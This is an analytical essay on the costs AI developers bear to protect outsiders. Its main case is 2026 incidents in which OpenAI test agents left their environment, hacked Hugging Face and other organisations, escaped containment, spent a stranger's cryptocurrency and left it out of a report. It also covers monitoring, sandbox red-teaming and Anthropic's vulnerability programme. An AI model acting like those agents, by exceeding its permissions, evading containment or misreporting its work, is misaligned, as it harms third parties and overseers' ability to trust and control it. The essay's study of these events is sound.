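# Whether AI developers should accept capability or speed costs to avoid harm to third parties

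## What does it mean for a developer to bear a cost for outsiders?

A company training an AI system can run software that monitors what the system does during training and alerts an engineer if, say, it tries to access a computer without permission. This takes computing power that the company could have used for a better model or faster service for its customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. In exchange, the company lowers the chance that its system will damage a stranger's website.

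AI developers face many such choices. They can test a model for another month before release, refuse requests that look dangerous, or install cleaner generators at a data centre. Anything a developer gives up to reduce harm is a *safety cost*, whether computing power, performance, time or revenue.

Some of these costs need no special argument because the developer earns the money back. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer. Dung and Mai (2025) observe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this method is commercially valuable because it makes models more helpful and less prone to insults, which companies would want even if they had no concern about catastrophes. Costs are harder to justify when the developer bears them but most of the benefit goes to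 people who will never pay it anything.

### Customers, users and third parties

A customer pays for an AI system and a user operates it. They are often the same person, though an employer may buy a licence for its staff. A *third party*, or outsider, is a person or organisation affected by an AI system that they have not built, bought or used. A hospital can pay for a developer's chatbot and still be an outsider to that developer's training run, if an experimental model from the run floods the hospital's public website with requests that cancelling the chatbot would not stop.

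Customers have ways to protect themselves. They can refuse to buy, bargain over terms, or leave for a competitor, and each of these costs the developer money. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build the contrast with outsiders into a model of a market with one developer and a large population of households. The wellbeing of a household in a given period is

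$$v = y + \left[u - E(i^2) - p\right] I - E(e^2)$$

where $y$ is income, $u$ is the benefit of using the AI system and $p$ is its price. $I$ equals 1 if the household buys and 0 if it does not. $E(i^2)$ is the harm that the household expects from its own use, such as bad decisions into which the system manipulates it, and $E(e^2)$ is the harm it expects from use by everybody else. Because $E(i^2)$ sits inside the brackets, a household that does not buy escapes it. $E(e^2)$ sits outside them, and the household suffers it whether it buys or not.

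Suppose the benefit is worth 10 to the household, and it expects to suffer 3 worth of harm from its own use. It will then pay up to 7. If it learns of a defect that raises the expected harm to 5, it will pay only up to 5, so the developer has a reason to fix the defect. But if the expected harm from other people's use doubles, the household will still pay up to 7. In the model, the developer weighs that external harm only because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the externality hurts the developer too. The developer uses its own estimate of the harm, whatever households believe.

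This slightly exaggerates how safe customers are. They can turn down only the risks they know about, and later in the paper Guerreiro and colleagues examine households whose biases lead them to overlook the harm they do to themselves. But a customer who learns of the danger can act on it alone, which the household in the equation cannot do about $E(e^2)$.

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, says externalities occur when decisions about consumption, production or investment affect people not directly involved in the transaction. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, whose definition the Cato Institute quotes, adds that the effect must not work through the price system. That condition excludes some real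 losses. A household that breathes exhaust from a nearby data centre suffers an externality. If the data centre also bids up the price of electricity, the household is again a third party made worse off, but on Laffont's definition this loss is not an externality because it comes through a price.

Externalities can also be benefits. Research is the usual example, because knowledge spreads beyond the firm that paid for it. A developer that delays a useful system may therefore deprive outsiders of benefits as well as spare them harm, so caution is not always good for third parties.

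In principle, outsiders could bargain too, by paying or persuading a developer to take more care. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, follows the economist Ronald Coase in listing what such a bargain requires: clear property rights, low negotiation costs, and no uncertainty or gap in information between the parties. AI developers and outsiders rarely meet those conditions. For example, Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies in unauthorised ways in June 2026. The company's own review found the activity in mid-August, and the agencies received their notices between 10 and 24 September. For about three months, as far as the agencies could tell, they had nothing to bargain about. Even an outsider who knows of the risk has trouble checking whether a developer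 has taken the precautions it promised, and Helbling includes that inability to verify among the obstacles that make a bargain infeasible.

Outsiders can sometimes protect themselves or seek redress. A town may be able to refuse planning permission for a data centre, a website owner can block some automated visitors, and people who are harmed can sue. These remedies are slower and less certain than cancelling a subscription, and most depend on someone else's decision.

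### Three routes by which harm reaches outsiders

Harm can begin during a developer's own training and testing, before a product exists. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a browser or the ability to run code. Developers train agents by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If the tasks require the live internet, the agent practises partly on other people's computers. One of the tasks behind the Australian incident was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. That question is harmless, but a score that rewards the right answer does not by itself penalise an agent for how it got there.

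The Australian agencies were not alone, as OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September 2026 about the activity of its agents in training and testing. It did so after a review that followed the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The figure counts notices rather than injuries. Infobae reports that OpenAI sends a notice when a model gets around its security controls without authorisation or affects the availability of somebody else's systems, and errs on the side of sending one when it is unsure whether data were meant to be public. The incidents range from the use of exposed passwords and other credentials to agents posting unwanted content on university and government pages.

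Once a product is on sale, its users can harm other people. If a user makes a sexual image of a woman without her consent, she bears the psychological and social harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of image to explain why the cost of developing a product can be lower than its total cost to society.

Data centres can also harm outsiders, separately from the models they run. A data centre powered by gas turbines can send exhaust over the homes of people who have never used a chatbot. This is a classic externality. A polluter that counts only its own costs produces more than it would if it also paid for its neighbours' health care and lost business.

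What a developer can do about harm to outsiders, and what it must give up, depends on how the harm arises. During training, the developer chooses the tasks, tools and network connection, so it can prevent much of the harm without refusing customers anything, though this uses computing power and time. When users cause the harm, the developer has to tell bad requests from good ones, and its mistakes affect honest users. Cleaner power for a data centre costs money, possibly a lot, but doesn't make the model less capable.

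### What a developer gives up

A *safeguard* is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. OpenAI sorts its own into monitoring, alignment (training that makes a model less inclined to take harmful or unauthorised actions) and security measures that limit what a model can access. Each places burdens on the developer, some one-time and others ongoing.

Computing power for monitoring is a recurring cost that grows with the amount of work the developer monitors. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for this overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Some of the burden may still fall on users, through slower service or a later release, because a chip that is checking an agent's work is not training a model or answering a question.

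Lost performance also recurs for as long as the weaker model stays in service. In its narrow sense, *safety tax* means this loss, the amount by which a safeguard makes a model worse at harmless tasks. Dung and Mai use the term more broadly, for any cost that safety may require, though they regard reduced performance as the central one. Their extreme example is a rule that nobody may build anything better than the AI systems of 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, so the rule would be very safe, but the benefits of better systems are so large that many developers would break it. A less extreme example is Scientist AI, a proposed design that would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it. Dung and Mai expect it to avoid several dangers that common training methods don't prevent, but also to be substantially less capable for the foreseeable future, which gives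 developers a strong reason to build something else. The size of the tax therefore affects safety as well as profit, because a safeguard protects people only if developers adopt it.

*Over-refusal* occurs when a model or filter blocks a legitimate request. For example, a security engineer asks for help testing her own company's server, and the filter blocks the request because it resembles an attack. Each such refusal hurts the user first, and it hurts the developer when the user moves to a competitor.

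Delay is usually a one-off. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments. The engineering work behind such a change is also mostly a one-off, although new defences need upkeep. But a developer that adds a month of testing before every release faces a recurring delay. Some expenses are neither clearly one-off nor clearly recurring. OpenAI's search of its logs for past incidents costs more than half a million dollars a day, according to Infobae, but will end once the company has searched them all.

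Lost revenue can be temporary or ongoing. A postponed launch costs the developer some months of sales, whereas withholding a capability from most customers costs it money for as long as the restriction lasts. Much of the lost revenue results from the other losses, so adding them together can overstate the cost of a safeguard. If a filter makes a product less useful and customers leave, the lost usefulness and the lost sales are largely the same loss.

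Many developers decide in advance when to accept such costs. A *safety framework* is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and a *capability threshold* is a level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A typical commitment is that if tests find a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will add security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until safeguards meet a set standard.

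When a test result reaches a threshold in a developer's safety framework, the developer in effect has to pay for further safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI already monitored its stronger models when they used tools in RL training and evaluations, but after that date it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and systems that operate autonomously. They therefore usually set no limit on the exhaust from a data centre, and an agent can be a nuisance to a university's website without coming near a threshold.

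### Three disputes

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about what developers should do, because they disagree about how large the costs are. The 20% figure is OpenAI's estimate of its own overhead, and OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially between kinds of work. For the rest of its new security programme, it reports "great cost and delays" to research but gives no number. Developers have a reason to give high estimates if they want lighter rules or credit for their caution.

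It is also not settled that bearing these costs reduces harm. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well safety practices work outside the laboratory, partly because too few incidents are publicly recorded. Any reduction in harm also depends on the model's *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If one company turns away a criminal who then gets the same help from another, the first company has borne the cost of a safeguard without making the victim safer.

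The last dispute is about who should decide whether a risk is acceptable. At present the developer mostly decides, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established way for anyone else to validate its judgement before release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the only way to address the risks appropriately is "to ship product and learn". Guerreiro and colleagues, who quote him, would instead have a regulator either approve a system at once or require a trial on a limited number of people, then use the trial results to allow full release or withdraw the system. Their scheme needs a regulator that can judge the results in time, but major legislation takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

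## What did developers give up after their agents broke into other organisations?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In the ten weeks after it discovered the breach, OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice, delayed one model and shelved the public release of another. Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside organisations, took narrower steps. These events allow a comparison between what a developer gave up and what its victims lost, although OpenAI itself supplied most of the figures.

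### What the victims lost, and when they found out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems exploit software flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model will need, and it ran this one without many of the protections in its public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck left their test environment and searched other organisations' systems for answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

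The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and they copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, and that other customers' models and data were unharmed. Hugging Face's customers therefore lost little, but the company had to investigate the break-in and deal with the stolen credentials.

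None of this helped the agents in the test. Many already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

In the same episode, the agents took over part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the episode affected four services besides Hugging Face.

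Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed its part in it. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and staff linked the company's agents to the intrusion the next day, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed after repairs.

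The Australian agencies waited longer, including roughly four to six weeks after OpenAI had found the activity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the AI agents had reached non-public files on the website of Medicare, the public health system, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*, a Bulgarian account of the BBC's reporting.

Many of the other cases among the more than 100 organisations OpenAI notified look milder. At the US Census Bureau, the agents used tools meant for software developers to get information that OpenAI says was public. They also took data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and republished it on another website. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* quotes OpenAI as saying that some organisations may look at the evidence and decide that nothing worrying happened, while others may find a weakness to fix.

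Some cases were plainly worse. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. More incidents had emerged a month before the lawsuit. According to *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026), models that OpenAI had asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

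Outsiders cannot yet say how many times agents broke into other organisations. By the time California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents. The state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80. Neither number is a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

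### The first stop: July and August

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by shutting down the service that supplies isolated virtual computers for training. It also stopped *inference* (running a model to produce output) wherever its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

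OpenAI's two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, including some of the training for Astra. The pause began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). The public learned of it on 18 August. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

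OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made them more urgent. It also pointed to Astra, which had played no part in the attack but was showing signs of a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires a halt. The timing suggests that the breach triggered the first pause, which began before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

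Two further restrictions lasted longer. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, when the run met new security requirements. OpenAI has not said when the hold began, but if it began when the company discovered the breach, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra itself came out later than planned. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and said it had delayed parts of the development and release over several weeks. AFP reported that the release began on 3 September. Outsiders cannot calculate the length of the delay without the original launch date. OpenAI also planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to only a small group of testers at first, and it warned other users that its checks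 might interrupt legitimate work, even some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### The second stop: September

On 20 September, an agent in an environment that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI published a report on the incident five days later. By then it had again stopped training its most capable models, and a senior employee, Micah Carroll, said "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had strengthened its systems.

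Some news copies, including NDTV's syndicated *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the agent's escape to 2 September, probably because they dropped the zero from "20". These articles drew on OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, which rules out the earlier date. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the post's statement that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the date Kahn takes from OpenAI's incident report.

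The incident also exposed a fault in one of the new safeguards. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the training run continued for about two hours until human reviewers stepped in. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the automatic shutdown failed.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, while training was stopped. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This may have been the most expensive decision of the summer, because a finished but unreleased model earns nothing from the public. Besides protecting outsiders, OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a company that lets an agent into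 its own files also wants it to respect its permissions.

### What carried on

OpenAI kept selling its products throughout the first pause, which it described in its August newsletter as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The second stop was broader, but the company later described the work it restarted as training and *internal* inference, which implies that customers could still use the models already on sale.

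OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that in the week after 7 August, when Astra came under stricter rules, the computing power used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power used for RL on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

Those figures are enough to work out the effect on the total. Let $A$ be the computing power for Astra-class RL before the new rules and $O$ the amount for other models. The increase in one was 85% of the decrease in the other, so

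$$0.172\,O = 0.85 \times 0.592\,A$$

which makes $O$ about $2.9A$. The part of the fall that other models did not take up was $0.15 \times 0.592\,A$, or about $0.09A$, out of an original total of $3.9A$. RL computing as a whole therefore fell by only about 2%.

The restriction removed more than half of Astra's RL computing but left few chips idle, because OpenAI's researchers found other uses for them within a week. OpenAI still lost something, since the researchers had presumably put the chips on Astra because they thought that was the best use for them. Moving work from Astra to less advanced models also limits how much the restriction can have protected outsiders. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. The move makes outsiders safer only if the less advanced models run under adequate safeguards, and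 OpenAI did extend its strictest rules to all other cybersecurity work.

The July shutdown had a bigger effect. OpenAI reports that its RL computing fell sharply while its teams rebuilt their methods. Some of Astra's training continued during that time, and most of the computing used for Astra-class RL between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures.

### Anthropic's narrower response

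Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had also hacked an outside system. Meta blamed a mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's congressional website.

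The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic took the position that it did not need one, saying its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That claim applies only when the safeguards are in place and working. Anthropic's agents had reached real organisations through tests that people had set up wrongly, so good safeguards would not have been enough unless staff and contractors also applied them correctly every time.

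Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the set of tasks, tools and simulated or real systems in which a model practises. Pausing only the risky ones lets a developer keep training the same model on other tasks. OpenAI instead defined its first pause by model, though some RL on Astra continued, mostly to test the new safeguards.

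The narrower approach requires a developer to give up less, and it could be just as safe if the developer can tell which environments are dangerous. OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt that developers can. Before July, it concentrated its monitoring on large RL runs and its own staff's use of its models, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not run the monitors on the tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

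Anthropic had also made a commercial concession before any of these disclosures. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest cybersecurity abilities, and a product manager called the launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has not said how much that choice or its August halts cost.

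### What is known of the price

Time is the easiest loss to count. The restart on 1 October came 73 days after the breach was discovered on 20 July. During that time, OpenAI paused at least part of the RL on the models closest to release for about 14 days and stopped RL on its most capable models for 11. Adding these figures together would be misleading, because the two stops covered different work and some projects lost far more time than others.

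OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" without giving a figure, and its engineers had to move from other projects to security and alignment work. The best partial figure is for OpenAI's search of its past logs, which Infobae reported costs more than half a million dollars a day. The search covers about 50 petabytes and should take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. At that rate, each month would cost more than $15 million. This money pays for finding past harm, and OpenAI would owe victims that search even if it had never paused anything.

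Testing the repairs also used computing power. During the September stop, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of copies of its research systems. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) reports that these experiments consumed hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If the total were 300 billion tokens, a customer paying $10 per million would have been billed $3 million. OpenAI's own cost would have been lower.

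There is no sign so far that OpenAI lost sales. In the week it announced the first pause, OpenAI said in its newsletter that its business was at an inflection point. Business customers were bringing in more than half of its revenue, and it was about to start selling advertisements in 31 more European markets. But a company newsletter is unlikely to report lost sales, and August was early to look for them. Customers buy finished models, so two lost weeks of training would show up months later, as a product that arrives late or performs a little worse than a rival's. Even then, the effect of the pause would be difficult to separate from everything else that affects sales.

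OpenAI's own analysis suggests that it would have given up less by taking more care beforehand. It ran its current monitoring system over the records of the attack and found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. For one set of tests, that seems a small burden compared with weeks of stopped training and a months-long search of old logs.

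The comparison makes the monitor look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI improved it after the attack using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. An earlier version might have missed the signs. In May, a member of staff noticed without a monitor's help that something was wrong, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A better procedure for passing on such warnings would have used almost no computing power.

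### Did harm to outsiders fall?

OpenAI's evidence that its newer model, Astra, is safer includes an experiment it built after the Hugging Face breach. It put the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of them possibly unsolvable, in a simulated environment where a model could keep working on the problem or try to break into tempting targets outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these forbidden targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

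In a related test, the system refused an action that a model had proposed. Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

These are large differences in the behaviour that caused the harm in July. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them on its own models and published the results two days before it began releasing Astra. The simulation also ran with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off or set only to monitor, so the 56% figure does not measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacks outsiders in ordinary use.

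A result of zero is also weak evidence unless the number of runs is large, and OpenAI's post does not give that number. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is $(1-p)^n$, which stays above 5% as long as $p$ is below about $3/n$. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 30 in 1,000 agents. In July the agents shared what they discovered, so a few misbehaving agents could make it possible for hundreds to do the same.

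Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack often reasoned about how the test would grade them. A model that does this could behave well when a trap is obvious and less well elsewhere. There is no direct evidence that Astra did so. However, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that good results for one model do not reliably carry over to the next.

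The pause doesn't explain the improvement either. OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes to the earliest stage of training, before RL begins. Some of this work must have started before July, so the result is better evidence for long-term spending on alignment than for stopping training after an accident.

OpenAI's new safeguards had a mixed record outside the laboratory. The escape of 20 September came a month after OpenAI announced them, so they had failed at their basic purpose of keeping agents off the internet. But the escape did much less harm than the July attack. One agent sent questions to a chatbot in September, whereas about 700 agents took part in July, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. There may also have been another incident in September.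 Transluce, a research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to that claim when Kahn wrote.

Before the restart on 1 October, OpenAI made a change that goes further than anything it did in August. Its most advanced models no longer train on the live internet and instead practise browsing and searching in an offline copy. If the copy stays isolated, an agent in training cannot damage a third party's website, whatever it tries. The models could end up less used to the real web, and that loss would continue after the pause ended, though OpenAI has not published a measurement of it.

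It is uncertain whether the barrier holds. OpenAI set agents to attack its systems, and they found ways to escape and reach the live internet. The company says it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training, and that the agents found no easy route that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified the fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

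The same exercise also benefited people with no connection to OpenAI. Its agents discovered that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, could let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them. The release helped users of web software that relies on Brotli, although OpenAI had accepted the safety trade-off for its own reasons.

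The latest escape in IBTimes UK's account of California's complaint was on 20 September. The break-ins that Kovacs describes became public on 16 October but happened earlier. It is too soon to conclude that the incidents have stopped, because California filed its complaint only 46 days after training resumed, and the Australian agencies did not learn for about three months that OpenAI's agents had been in their systems.

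## What happened when the harm came from the product or the data centre?

OpenAI stopped work after its agents had broken into other organisations. Anthropic had no attack to respond to when, earlier, in April 2026, it had to decide whether to sell everyone a finished model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to decide whether to let users turn photographs of real people into sexual images, and whether to run gas turbines near people's homes so that it could open data centres sooner.

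### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose programming skill also makes it good at finding *vulnerabilities*, flaws that let an attacker crash a computer, take it over or steal data from it. Before its launch, it found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

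Most of the people these flaws endanger have no dealings with Anthropic. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that a browser relies on to recognise a bank's website. A customer who had never heard of wolfSSL or Claude could then have typed her password into a perfect copy of the site.

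In its technical report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason for not planning a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

The argument for this arrangement depends on timing. Attackers and defenders can search the same code with the same model, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. A defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair (a *patch*), test it and persuade users to install it. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and installation takes longer. Attackers can strike during those weeks if everyone gets the model on the same day, but giving it to defenders first lets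 them finish some of the repairs before attackers start looking.

Anthropic expected this head start to be short. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Only three months later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up. It donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. The free use presumably costs Anthropic less than its face value. After the free period, partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens, which Anthropic can presumably produce for less.

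The forgone sales are harder to estimate. Anthropic began selling a safer version of Mythos in June, so general customers waited about two months and could buy its other models in the meantime. The loss is therefore the extra amount they would have paid for Mythos during that time, plus any sales still lost to the remaining restrictions. But Anthropic also gained some of the world's largest technology companies as users of its newest model.

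### Flaws found and flaws fixed

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

By October the count was much larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic had found about 5,500 more in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 released patches, which would cover about 7% of the flaws if each patch repaired one.

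The partners' figures come from a survey that only 33 organisations answered. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher. About 200 organisations had joined or been invited by June, so the total would be roughly five or six times higher if the others found as many flaws, on average, as those that replied. They may have found fewer, because most of them joined later and organisations with good results had more reason to answer.

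Outsiders can check the open-source work more closely. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows each flaw from discovery to repair, and on 2 November it gave these totals:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
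| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without the outside check, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of what they received. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. Anthropic explained the low rate then by saying that most reports were still recent, but that explanation is weaker after seven months.

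Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September, and compares them with all 37,966 candidate flaws. That comparison makes the programme look worse than it is, because only about one in seven candidates had been reported to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about.

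The claim that repairs have almost stopped also looks wrong. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, himself noted that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in early September. Two months later it showed 629. The ledger and the dashboard have disagreed for months, though, and Anthropic's results would be easier to trust if it reconciled them. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checked VulnCheck's analysis against the dashboard and accepts part of the criticism. It adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software quietly, so neither count includes those repairs.

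None of these numbers measures attacks prevented. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and knows of only two of those flaws that attackers have used. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic claimed. But attackers would probably also have used few of the flaws if defenders had repaired them in time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which flaws attackers would have found without the programme.

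### The work passed to maintainers

Project Glasswing protects some third parties partly by making more work for others, the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. They must read every bug report, including the mistaken ones, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had assessed 34 of them by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity ones. Curl is only one of 680 projects and cannot represent them all, and security experts have examined its code for years, so there is less left to find. But Claude also overstated the severity of flaws in other projects. Garrity found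 that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

Anthropic does bear some of this burden. It pays outside firms to check findings, includes a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending a large batch. But from January 2027 it will give maintainers less time, cutting the wait between reporting a serious flaw and making it public from 90 days to 30, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Less serious flaws will get 45 days.

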